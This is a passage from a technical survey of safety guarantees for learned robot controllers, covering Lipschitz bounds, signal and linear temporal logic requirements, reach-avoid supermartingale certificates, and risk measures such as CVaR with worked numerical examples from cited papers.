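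Many robots meet the stability condition for chunking because of their low-level controllers. Zhang and colleagues note that if a learned policy commands positions and a fast conventional controller tracks them, the system the policy controls is already stable. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests this condition state by state. The method changes one action, replays the rest unchanged and measures whether the resulting deviation grows or shrinks. This can reveal states in which a long chunk would be risky, but only among the states tested.

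If the machine needs feedback, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, so that the recordings also contain the expert's corrections. They prove that this prevents exponential growth without querying the expert again. In simulations of a running robot and a humanoid, large enough noise improved performance considerably. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie had already shown that ordinary imitation with smooth policies works if the expert's states are spread widely enough. In the example of machines A and B, a few demonstrations with p different from zero would have revealed the missing gain.

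### Robust controllers that change quickly with the task

A policy may also receive a description of its task, such as a target position, and sensitivity to that input is a separate matter from sensitivity to sensor readings. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied how the best controller changes when the task changes. Their machine is linear,

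x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where w is a disturbance, and the reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by stating how much each deviation costs, and R sets the cost of action. For each Q, control theory gives an optimal controller u = K(Q)x. An ordinary controller maximises the expected reward under random disturbances, while a robust one maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of limited total energy, a requirement known as H∞ robustness.

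Under three technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues proved that the map from Q to the robust controller has a Lipschitz constant at least

α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

times that of the map to the ordinary controller. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the extreme values of A, B and R occur in the same direction. The factor has no upper limit, because it grows as ‖A‖ shrinks.

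The factor can also be too small to show which map is more sensitive. For a one-dimensional machine with B = R = 1, α is 1 and the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). The theorem's stability condition requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26. The factor is 3.3 at ‖A‖ = 0.05, but at 0.25 it is only 0.67, which is too small. The proof is therefore most informative for machines that lose nearly all of their state within one step. In numerical experiments with four-dimensional systems, the robust map was consistently more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

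A more sensitive map should be harder to learn from a limited set of tasks. Slutzky and colleagues take this claim from earlier literature and do not prove it for their setting, but they test it by training networks to imitate controllers with and without safety requirements. The errors below measure the distance between a network's actions and those of the controller it imitates.

| System | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
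|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten-dimensional | Robust to disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear, ten-dimensional | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids marked regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Robust to disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.33 | 25 |

The quadcopter's tasks differed only in the target position. Its learner matched all three teachers closely on training targets, but on new targets its error was about six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the ordinary one. A language model trained on customer-record tasks showed a smaller gap, 25.9 against 16.9. All these experiments used imitation, so they don't show whether an agent that learns by trial and error would have the same difficulty.

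The theorem concerns how much the controller changes from one task to another, not how steeply either controller responds to its inputs. A robust controller for a fixed task may respond gently to its sensors, even if a slightly different task requires a noticeably different controller. A single Lipschitz bound on all inputs of a multi-task policy would limit its response to both the sensor readings and the task description, so a bound that suppresses sensor noise could also exclude the robust controllers. The developer can avoid this by bounding the response to the sensors separately and letting the policy change faster with the task description, which usually carries no sensor noise.

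## Temporal-logic requirements and computer-checked certificates

A temporal-logic formula describes how the machine should move, so a Lipschitz bound on the policy's actions can't satisfy it directly. In signal temporal logic (STL), however, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, called the robustness degree, is a Lipschitz function of the trajectory. A small change in the motion can therefore reduce this margin only slightly.

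### How much margin a deviation can remove

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall for the next 10 seconds. On its planned path it never comes closer than 0.80 m, a margin of 0.30 m. If its actual position is always within 0.12 m of its planned position at the same moment, the robot stays at least 0.68 m from the wall, a margin of at least 0.18 m.

The same reasoning works for any STL formula about distances. Moving the robot by 0.12 m changes its distance to a fixed object by at most 0.12 m. "Not" only reverses the sign of a margin. "And" and "always" take the smallest of several margins, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "until" does both. If each margin changes by at most 0.12 m, so do their minimum and maximum.

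The quantities in the formula must be scaled so that the margin can be compared with the deviation. If the wall requirement uses squared distance, d² ≥ 0.25, the planned run has a margin of 0.39, and a deviation of 0.12 m can reduce it by about 0.18. If a formula caps the change in the command, the allowance for deviation needs a factor of 2, because the commands at two successive steps can deviate in opposite directions.

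A Lipschitz bound on the policy does not provide the missing 0.12 m. In the earlier example of a robot with L = 4 per metre and a sensor error of 1 cm, the bound on the deviation grew as (1.04ᵗ − 1) cm. It passes 12 cm after 66 steps and 30 cm after 88, so at 50 steps a second it can't guarantee any margin after the first 1.8 of the 10 seconds. If the policy has the same Lipschitz constant but the robot's own dynamics shrink differences by a tenth at each step, the deviation never exceeds 0.7 cm, and the margin stays above 0.29 m throughout the 10 seconds.

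The argument can also be too cautious, because it compares positions at the same moment. A robot that follows the planned path exactly but 0.2 seconds late, at 1 m/s, is up to 0.2 m from its planned position. The argument then guarantees a margin of only 0.10 m, even though the robot passes no closer to the wall than planned. The delay could matter if the requirement has a deadline.

### A tube around one successful run

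Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, proved that every STL formula has a Lipschitz continuous robustness measure. They define the measure for each basic statement using the distance to the set of states where the statement is true, and show that each logical operator preserves the Lipschitz property. A combined formula's Lipschitz constant is the largest of its parts' constants. Since a distance function has constant 1, the constant stays at 1 however long the formula is.

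The proof as printed needs three corrections. First, its measure for a basic statement is the negative of the distance to the set where the statement is true. This is zero everywhere inside the set, so no run could have a positive margin. Signed distance, positive inside the set and negative outside, fixes this and has the same Lipschitz constant. Second, the distance between two runs is defined as their smallest separation over time, but the proof needs the largest. Two runs that start at the same point have a smallest separation of zero, even if one later hits the wall. Third, the proof gives a formula and its negation the same measure, but negation should reverse the sign.

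With these corrections, a single successful demonstration is enough to define a safe tube. If the demonstration has a margin of 0.30 m, every run that stays within 0.30 m of it at every moment also satisfies the formula. To keep the machine inside, Akella and colleagues use a control barrier function, a function that is non-negative inside the allowed set and may fall only slowly near the edge. Theirs is

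h(x, t) = r² − L² · ‖x − s(t)‖²,

where s(t) is the demonstrated state at time t, r is the demonstration's margin and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the robustness measure. A filter changes any action that would make h fall faster than a chosen limit, for example 2h per second. With r = 0.30 m and L = 1, a robot 0.12 m from the demonstration may drift outwards at up to 0.63 m/s. At 0.29 m it may drift at only 2 cm/s, and at the edge of the tube it may not drift outwards at all.

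This filter limits deviation, which the policy's Lipschitz bound does not, but the theorem behind its guarantee assumes that the commands can push the state in every direction and have no upper limit. A wheeled robot that can't slide sideways violates the first assumption if the state includes its position and heading, and every real motor has a limit. The filter also changes the policy's actions, so the policy's Lipschitz bound does not cover the combined controller.

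### Requirements without a time limit

The margin argument deals with small deviations. Rare large ones, such as a slip on a wet floor, call for a probability of staying safe, which depends heavily on how long the requirement must hold. Suppose a robot has a probability of 0.0001 of slipping into an unsafe state at each step. At 50 Hz, it stays safe for 20 seconds (1,000 steps) with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, for an hour with a probability of about one in 66 million, and forever with probability 0.

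In linear temporal logic (LTL), "always safe" means safe forever. The robot satisfies this formula with probability 1 if slips are impossible, but with probability 0 if they have any positive probability at each step. The probability of satisfying an LTL formula can therefore jump when the environment changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Making the policy smoother can't remove this jump unless it makes slips impossible.

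The jump also makes LTL requirements hard to learn from experience. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with one safe state and two actions. One action always stays in the safe state, while the other leaves it for good with a small probability δ. The agent doesn't know which is which. If δ is 0.0001 and the agent tries each action 10,000 times from the safe state, it has a 37 per cent chance of never leaving that state. If it then chooses the wrong action for ever, it satisfies the formula with probability 0, whereas the other action would satisfy it with probability 1. More trials help for this δ, but any fixed number of trials is too few if δ is small enough.

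The usual standard for learning algorithms is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It requires an algorithm to be nearly optimal, with high probability, on all but a limited number of learning steps. That limit may depend on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, but not on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues explain that earlier work had proved that no algorithm meets this standard for LTL in general.

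Extra knowledge can make learning possible again. If an engineer knows that any slip that can happen has a probability of at least 0.0001, the chance that such a slip never appears in 100,000 trials is less than 1 in 20,000. Fixing the number of steps in advance also works, but it changes what some formulas mean. "Visit the office again and again" and "from some time on, stay in the office" are different requirements for a robot that runs forever. In a logic for finite runs, both mean only that the robot is in the office at the last step.

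### Discounted LTL

Alur and colleagues instead study a version of LTL that gives less weight to later events. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually p" has the value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, or 1 if it never fails.

With λ = 0.999, the robot that slips with probability 0.0001 per step has an expected value of about 0.909 for "always safe". At a slip probability of 0.00001, the value is 0.990. It no longer jumps, but approaches 1 smoothly as the slip probability approaches 0. Learning also becomes possible because the agent can ignore the distant future. A failure after about 6,900 steps lowers the value by less than 0.001.

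But the value is no longer a probability of safety. A robot that is certain to slip at step 5,000, after 100 seconds, has a value of 0.993, and the robot with a value of 0.909 will also slip eventually. A developer who needs an upper bound on the probability of failure during an eight-hour shift has to calculate it separately.

Discounting can also produce a strange compromise when a requirement is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a robot must always stay on dry floor and eventually reach its charger, but the only route crosses a wet patch. In ordinary LTL, every policy fails. In discounted LTL, "and" takes the smaller of the two values, so if the crossing is short, the best policy waits on the dry floor long enough to make both values about 0.5. With λ = 0.999, it waits 693 steps, nearly 14 seconds, before crossing. Alur and colleagues analyse a two-state example with the same structure.

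This robot has to count steps, and its command changes abruptly when the count reaches 693, even though its observations have not changed. The memory needed grows as λ approaches 1. If a formula uses several discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory.

| Requirement | Memory the best policy needs | Known method to compute it if probabilities are known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
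| LTL | Finite | Yes | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | Finite | Yes | Possible |
| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | Sometimes infinite | Open question | Possible |

Policies for ordinary LTL requirements can also need memory. Manganaris and colleagues explain that any LTL formula can be translated into an automaton, a device with a finite number of internal states that change as events occur. For the office robot that must keep returning to two offices, the automaton records which office comes next. The policy needs this record as an input because, at the same spot in the corridor, the robot should turn left for one office and right for the other. Since the command can reverse as soon as the record changes, a useful Lipschitz bound for such a policy limits its response to the sensors separately for each state of the automaton.

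### Smoothed scores as training rewards

A developer can train a policy on an STL formula by using the robustness degree as the reward. Besides the corners in its minima and maxima, the exact degree has the drawback that usually only one of the margins affects it at any moment. Suppose a walking robot must stay upright and keep moving forward, with margins of 0.05 and 0.30. If the robot learns to move faster and raises the second margin to 0.50, the minimum is still 0.05, so its reward doesn't increase. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, call this the shadowing problem, a term from earlier work.

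Smoothed scores replace the minimum with a function that responds to all margins. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Their algorithm records sample trajectories, shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises its smoothed score, and then trains the policy to produce trajectories like the improved ones. For n margins r₁ to rₙ, the smoothed minimum is

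−(1/β) · log Σ exp(−β·rᵢ),

where a larger β makes it sharper. It never exceeds the true minimum and falls short by at most (log n)/β.

These scores can lose soundness, the property that a positive score always means the run satisfies the formula. The smoothed minimum is sound, but it can reject good runs. If a robot keeps a margin of 0.30 m at all 500 readings of a 10-second run, its smoothed score with β = 10 is 0.30 − 0.62 = −0.32. The smoothed maximum used for "eventually" can instead accept bad runs, as in the earlier charger example. With the same β, a robot that waits 0.5 m outside its charging area for all 400 readings of an 8-second window scores about +0.10. With β = 100, these errors shrink to about 0.06, but the corners become nearly as sharp as they were before smoothing.

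Other scores combine the margins in ways that reduce shadowing. The table compares "and" under four scores. The mean-based score, which Singh and Saha describe from earlier work, uses a geometric mean when all the margins are positive. Otherwise, it averages the violations, counting every satisfied part as zero.

| Two margins | Exact minimum | Smoothed minimum, β = 10 | Mean-based score | Plain average |
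|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.168 | 0.175 |
| 0.05 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| −0.05 and 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.050 | −0.025 | 0.225 |

The plain average clearly increases with progress, but in the last row a run that violates the formula still gets a good score. The mean-based score has the right sign in every row, but it is awkward for training because it jumps from 0.22 to 0 when the larger margin is 0.50 and the smaller one falls to zero.

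Singh and Saha designed a smooth score that also reduces shadowing, and they state that it is not sound. They argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound because it is used to guide training. In their simulated control tasks, controllers trained with this score consistently did better than those trained with the other smoothed or averaged scores. They judged the finished controllers with the exact robustness degree, so a bad controller could not pass because of an optimistic reward. Their measure of control effort averages the squared action, so it doesn't detect oscillation. By this measure, a command that flips between +0.1 and −0.1 takes less effort (0.01) than a steady command of 0.5 (0.25).

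Training a policy to maximise the average robustness degree does not guarantee that every run meets the requirement, even when the exact degree is used. If nine runs in ten have a margin of 0.30 m and the tenth ends 0.5 m inside a forbidden area, the average is still +0.22 m.

### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

A certificate is a function whose checked properties prove that the closed loop meets a requirement. For a machine with random disturbances, a common requirement is to reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one, with at least a stated probability p. The certificate for this is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It assigns a non-negative number V(x) to every state x and must satisfy three conditions:

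- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The case p = 0.99 shows why these conditions are enough. The machine starts with V at most 1 and can become unsafe only if V reaches 100. Since V is never negative and falls on average, it reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1 in 100, because a higher probability would push its expected value above 1. The machine also can't continue forever, because a non-negative quantity that starts at or below 1 can lose at least ε per step on average for no more than 1/ε steps on average.

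For example, a robot starts at position 1 in a row of numbered positions. Its goal is position 0, and position 6 is unsafe. At each step the policy moves it one place towards the goal, but with probability 0.2 a disturbance pushes it one place away instead. A suitable certificate is V = 2^(x−1), where x is the robot's position. V is 1 at the start and 32 at position 6, and its expected value after one step is 0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V. Because V falls on average, the certificate proves that the robot reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/32, or 96.9 per cent.

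The true probability is about 99.93 per cent. The function V = 3.9^(x−1) also satisfies the conditions and certifies a probability of 99.89 per cent for the same robot and policy. A certified probability is therefore a lower bound that depends on the certificate, so a low value doesn't show that the policy is dangerous.

Although the requirement has no deadline, the probability of meeting it doesn't fall to zero as it did for "always safe", because the robot is exposed to disturbances only until it reaches the goal, where the requirement ends. Tests on sampled runs of fixed length can't fully check such a requirement, because a run that hasn't reached the goal may still reach it later.

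### From a grid of points to every state

For a real robot, the third condition must hold at infinitely many states. The verifier that Badings and colleagues use divides the state space into cells, checks one point in each cell, and extends the result to the rest of the cell with Lipschitz constants. If the state moves a distance d away from the checked point, the policy's action changes by at most L_π·d. The next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)·d, and the expected value of V there by at most K·d, where

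K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the machine's dynamics and the policy. The verifier also computes a lower bound on V over the whole cell. If the expected next value at the checked point is below that bound by more than K times the cell's radius, the third condition holds everywhere in the cell.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose this margin is 0.05 at every checked point and K is 10. Each point then covers states up to 0.005 away in each coordinate, so the cells are 0.01 wide. A unit square needs 100² = 10,000 cells, and a six-dimensional unit cube needs 100⁶, or a trillion. Halving K doubles the cell width and divides the six-dimensional count by 2⁶ = 64. These counts are based on measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Badings and colleagues add up the differences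 instead, which requires narrower cells for the same K, although K is often smaller in that norm.

A smoother policy therefore takes less computation to verify. If L_V · L_f = 2, lowering the policy's Lipschitz constant from 20 to 4 lowers K from 42 to 10. This cuts the number of cells by a factor of about 18 in two dimensions and about 5,500 in six.

Smoothness also limits the effect of sensor errors, which the basic certificate ignores by assuming that the policy reads the true state. An error of size e changes the action by at most L_π·e, so it raises the expected next value of V by at most L_V·L_f·L_π·e. With L_π = 4, an error of 1 mm uses up 0.008 of the 0.05 margin and leaves 0.042 for the gaps between grid points. With L_π = 20, it uses up 0.04 and leaves 0.01. The cells must then be about 18 times narrower than with L_π = 4, so a six-dimensional grid needs about 30 million times as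 many.

But a low Lipschitz constant cannot make V decrease. The policy u = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and under it the unstable machine from the earlier example drifts away from its target. No certificate can prove that the machine reaches it, however fine the grid.

### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

A certificate that proves a high probability must be steep. To prove a probability of 99.9999 per cent, V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. If the two sets of states are 0.5 apart, L_V is at least about 2 million, so K is large even for a very smooth policy.

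Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network, W, to represent the logarithm of V. W must be at most 0 at the start and at least log(1/(1 − p)) in unsafe states, which is 13.8 when p is 99.9999 per cent. Over the same distance of 0.5, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant drops to about 28. Likewise, in the row of positions, the function 2^(x−1) rises by 1 between positions 1 and 2 and by 16 between positions 5 and 6, while its logarithm rises by 0.69 at every step.

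The third condition becomes

log E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(x) − ε,

where E is the expected value over the disturbance. This is harder to satisfy than a fall in the average of W itself, because the exponential gives extra weight to outcomes near the unsafe region. In exchange, the grid can be much coarser. In a worked example with a 99.99 per cent requirement, Badings and colleagues calculate that the cells can be more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds for the networks, which reduces K further.

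The method alternates between a learner, which adjusts both the certificate and the policy on sampled states, and a verifier, which then checks the grid. If a cell fails only because it is too wide, the verifier splits it. If the checked point itself breaks a condition, the verifier returns it to the learner as a counterexample. A typical task took 3 to 10 rounds. Because the learner may change the policy during these rounds, the certificate applies to the final policy, and any smoothness figure measured beforehand has to be measured again.

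The next table shows the highest of the tested probabilities that the method proved for each task, along with the average run time. The policy and certificate networks each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. A result counts if at least eight of ten repetitions finished within 30 minutes. The last column shows the same program's results without the logarithm and the tighter Lipschitz bounds.

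| Task | State variables | Probability proved | Time | Without the two improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 99.9% in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | Nothing |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 80% in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 80% in 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | Nothing at 90% or above |
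| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | Nothing |

In preliminary tests with four state variables, the method proved 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. A humanoid has dozens of joint angles and speeds, far more variables than the method handled in these tests.

The starting policies for these results were trained with a penalty on high Lipschitz constants. Badings and colleagues also tried starting policies trained by four other algorithms without that penalty. They could still prove the 99.9999 per cent bound for most of these policies on the two-dimensional tasks, but no single choice of the learner's settings worked reliably in every case. Some policies trained for a million steps failed where policies trained for less time by the same algorithm had passed. A smooth starting policy helps but is not essential, at least when the learner can change the policy.

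All these probabilities apply to a mathematical model with a known distribution of disturbances. A certified success probability of 99.9999 per cent leaves a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and an error in the modelled friction or mass of the robot could easily add a larger risk than that. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the dynamics for future work.

### Chains of certified policies

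A long task can be easier to certify in pieces. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) wrote the task in SpectRL, a language for sequences of reach-avoid tasks and choices between them. Their algorithm turns this specification into a graph whose edges are separate reach-avoid tasks, trains a policy and a certificate for each edge it needs, and multiplies the proven probabilities along the best path.

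The method was tested on a simulated agent that had to cross a square of nine rooms, from one corner to the opposite one, without touching the walls while subject to random disturbances. A single policy for the whole route occasionally hit a wall, and the verifier couldn't prove anything about it. The problem became manageable when it was split into room-to-room tasks, with a limit of four hours for each. The proven probabilities for single tasks ranged from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. The best route used three tasks, with probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which gave a guarantee of 33.0 per cent for the whole route.

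A guarantee of 33 per cent is far too weak for deployment, although none of the trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the combined controller entered an unsafe area. The guarantees for individual tasks multiply along a chain, so ten tasks at 99 per cent each give only about 90 per cent overall. Reaching 99 per cent overall would require about 99.9 per cent per task.

A smooth certificate can raise these figures. If the machine moves at most Δ per step and V has Lipschitz constant L_V, V can rise by at most L_V·Δ per step, so it takes at least about N = (λ − 1)/(L_V·Δ) steps to climb from 1 to the unsafe level λ. If V also falls on average to γ times its previous value at each step, Žikelić and colleagues prove that the probability of success is at least 1 − γᴺ/λ instead of 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 100, γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, this raises the guarantee from 99 to nearly 99.9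 per cent.

The combined controller may not be smooth even if each of its policies is, because the command can jump when the agent enters a target region and the controller switches to the next policy. The certificates remain valid, since each covers its own part of the route. But if an engineer adds a rate limiter to soften the switch, the machine no longer receives the actions that the verifier checked. The model then has to include the rate limiter, with its last command as an extra state variable, and each extra variable multiplies the number of cells.

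### Certificates in continuous time

The certificates described so far apply to models that move in discrete steps, which only approximate the continuous motion of a physical machine. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, point out that even a simple linear system can decay at a different rate in the two descriptions. After one unit of time, a state that loses half its value at each unit step has 50% of its value left, while one that follows dx/dt = −x/2 has about 61% left.

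Neustroev and colleagues' certificate replaces the expected change per step with the expected rate of change at each instant, which depends on the first and second derivatives of V. If V is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe region, the machine reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − α/β. A second pair of levels inside the goal region gives a similar bound on the probability that the machine then stays there permanently. The verifier checks these conditions with interval bounds on the networks and their derivatives instead of a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space. The researchers applied the method to standard models, including a pendulum that a neural controller balances upright.

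This proof requires a smooth policy because it assumes that the closed loop's equations are Lipschitz and have continuous, bounded derivatives with respect to the state. A policy that jumps between steering left and steering right at an obstacle violates this assumption. A ReLU policy generally does too, because its slope changes abruptly where its linear pieces meet.

The proof also assumes that the random disturbance vanishes at the target state. The guarantee of staying for good depends on some such assumption, because continuous random noise that was the same everywhere would eventually carry the machine out of any bounded region, just as a robot with a fixed chance of slipping at every step eventually slips.

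## Statistical evidence that risk is low

A requirement that risk be "low" can limit the average loss, the probability of a serious loss, or the average loss in the worst cases. The same controller can meet one of these limits and fail another. Suppose a delivery robot causes no damage on 95 trips out of 100, scrapes a wall on four, at €100 each, and crashes on one, at €2,000. The table compares this robot with two others, using these frequencies as the true probabilities.

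| Requirement limits | This robot | Same robot, if a crash costs €10,000 | A robot that does €24 of damage on every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | €24 | €104 | €24 |
| Probability of a cost above €500 (chance constraint) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of trips (CVaR) | €480 | €2,080 | €24 |

The robot that crashes and the one that does steady minor damage both meet an expected-cost limit of €25. The robot that crashes also meets a chance constraint of 1 per cent, however much a crash costs. Only the robot in the last column meets a CVaR limit of €100.

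Most constrained reinforcement learning limits expected costs. According to *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), this is convenient because ordinary value functions can estimate expected costs, but such limits do too little to prevent rare, severe losses.

Optimising under a chance constraint can also produce a policy that takes all the risk the constraint permits. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which one action is always safe and reaches the target half the time, while a riskier action succeeds more often but enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If 90 per cent safety is required, the best policy takes the riskier action in a quarter of all runs, which raises the probability of entering an unsafe state to the permitted limit of 0.1 (0.25 × 0.4).

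### Average smoothness and rare jumps

An average smoothness penalty can hide a rare jump. Suppose policy A changes its action by 0.01 in 999 transitions and by 2, the full action range, in one other, while policy B changes its action by 0.064 in all 1,000. Both have a mean squared change of about 0.0041.

CVaR shows that policy A is less smooth than policy B only if the tail fraction is small enough. Over the worst 0.1 per cent of transitions, the average change is 2 for policy A and 0.064 for policy B. Over the worst 5 per cent, it is 0.050 for policy A and 0.064 for policy B, so policy A looks smoother despite its jump.

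The unit of counting also matters, because a jump rate that is low per transition can be high per run. At 50 Hz, one jump per thousand transitions means one every 20 seconds on average. A developer who wants at most one jump in a hundred one-minute runs has to limit the probability per run, which at 50 Hz allows about one jump in 300,000 transitions.

Even an accurate estimate of how often rare jumps occur in a policy's output does not measure risk, because a jump may steer the robot into a wall or away from one. To measure risk, the loss has to be based on what the robot did, such as how close it came to the wall.

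### How far the tail can move between simulation and reality

Lipschitz continuity helps when a developer has measured the risk in simulation and wants to know how different it could be on the real machine. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the simulated and real runs are. It pairs them so that the average distance between paired runs is as small as possible. The distance between two runs here is their largest separation at any moment.

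Let W be this distance, α the tail fraction, and K the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the trajectory. Then

|CVaR in simulation − CVaR in reality| ≤ K · W/α.

*Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) states the bound in this form for financial losses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) credits the underlying inequality to work from 2013 and 2019. The bound applies to robots if the margins in the STL formula are distances, because the negative of the formula's robustness degree is then a loss with K = 1.

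With K = 1, a shift of 0.02 m and a 5 per cent tail, CVaR can change by up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 m. This happens if 95 per cent of the runs are identical in simulation and reality and the worst 5 per cent are each 0.4 m worse in reality, which gives an average shift of 0.02 m across all runs.

A stricter measure of the shift gives a smaller bound. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the factor α^(−1/p) for the Wasserstein distance of order p, which averages the p-th power of the distances and takes the p-th root. For p = 2 the factor is about 4.5 instead of 20. A root-mean-square shift of 0.02 m therefore changes CVaR by at most 0.09 m. If every real run stays within 0.02 m of its simulated partner, CVaR changes by at most 0.02 m, whatever the tail fraction.

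Some losses are not Lipschitz. A robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² but starts d metres too late hits the wall at √d metres per second, and the slope of √d is infinite at d = 0. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) covers losses like this, which satisfy a weaker condition called Hölder continuity. For the late-braking robot, the bound becomes √W/α. With an average shift of 2 cm, this bound allows the CVaR of the impact speed to rise by up to 2.8 m/s, so it is too loose to be of much use. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a shift of a millimetre can turn a near miss into a collision, and no bound of this kind applies.

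K depends only on the loss. The policy's Lipschitz constant affects W, because it limits how much a difference in sensor noise changes the motion. In the earlier example of a contracting loop with L = 4, a sensor error of 1 cm moves the robot by at most 0.7 cm in any run. If sensor error is the only difference between the simulator and the robot, CVaR changes by at most 0.7 cm. If the loop doesn't contract, the developer usually needs real runs to estimate W, and the most informative runs are rare.

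### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy fails each run independently with probability ε, the probability that it completes N runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If this probability is below 1 per cent and the policy has passed all N runs, the developer can claim with 99 per cent confidence that the policy's failure probability is at most ε.

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean runs needed for 99% confidence |
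|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million |

The number of state variables doesn't appear in this calculation, so the test works as well for a humanoid as for a pendulum. However, verifying a low failure rate takes many runs, which supermartingale certificates avoid for small models.

The claim also depends on where the runs start. In the earlier crate example, tests from random starting positions would almost always miss the failure on the centre line, but a robot that always starts on that line after deployment would fail every time.

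### Estimating how bad the failures are

A count of failures does not measure their severity. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead computed the robustness degree of each sampled run, reversed its sign to get a loss, and estimated the risk from those losses. A risk of −0.08 m means a safety margin of 8 cm, and a positive risk means a violation.

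Applying the risk measure to a whole run accounts for how small chances of violation at each reading can add up. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes other approaches that put chance constraints on the individual statements inside an STL formula. If a robot has to keep its distance from a wall with probability 99.9 per cent at each of 500 readings, up to half of its runs may still contain a violation.

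For a risk level of 0.9, the value at risk (VaR) is the loss that 90 per cent of runs do not exceed, and CVaR is the average over the remaining tenth. Because the sample may be lucky, Cleaveland and colleagues bound the true VaR by a higher percentile of the sample. The required increase is

√(log(π²N²/(3δ)) / (2N)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. With 50,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence it is 0.016, so the 91.6th percentile of the sample bounds the true 90th percentile. With 300 runs it is 0.16, which would require the 106th percentile, so the method gives no bound.

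The bound on CVaR also requires a known largest possible loss. If all 50,000 runs have a loss of 0 but the loss could be as high as 1, the bound is 0.055, because very bad runs could be too rare to appear in the sample. The printed formula uses the risk level where the paper's definition of CVaR uses the tail fraction, so with a risk level of 0.9 it would average over the worst 90 per cent of runs. The reported CVaR values are all higher than the matching VaR values, which suggests that the experiments used the correct formula.

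In the main test, a simulated F1/10 car (a one-tenth-scale racing car) had to take a right-angled turn in a corridor without touching the walls. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural controllers to steer using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). They recorded 50,000 runs for each controller with each of three models of the scanner. One model added only small noise to the true distances. Another dropped five randomly chosen rays for the whole run, as reflective surfaces might. The third was a neural network trained on real scanner data. The table shows the CVaR, in metres, for three of the controllers.

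| Controller | Small noise only | Five rays dropped | Learned from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

By this measure, all six controllers were safe on the scanner model used in training but unsafe on the other two. The ranking also changed. Controller 1 had the lowest risk on the training model and the second highest on both of the others, while controller 6 went from second worst to best. A statistical bound therefore holds for the real car only if the scanner model is accurate. The learned model was the most realistic, in that the controllers' commands on it were much closer to their commands on real scanner data.

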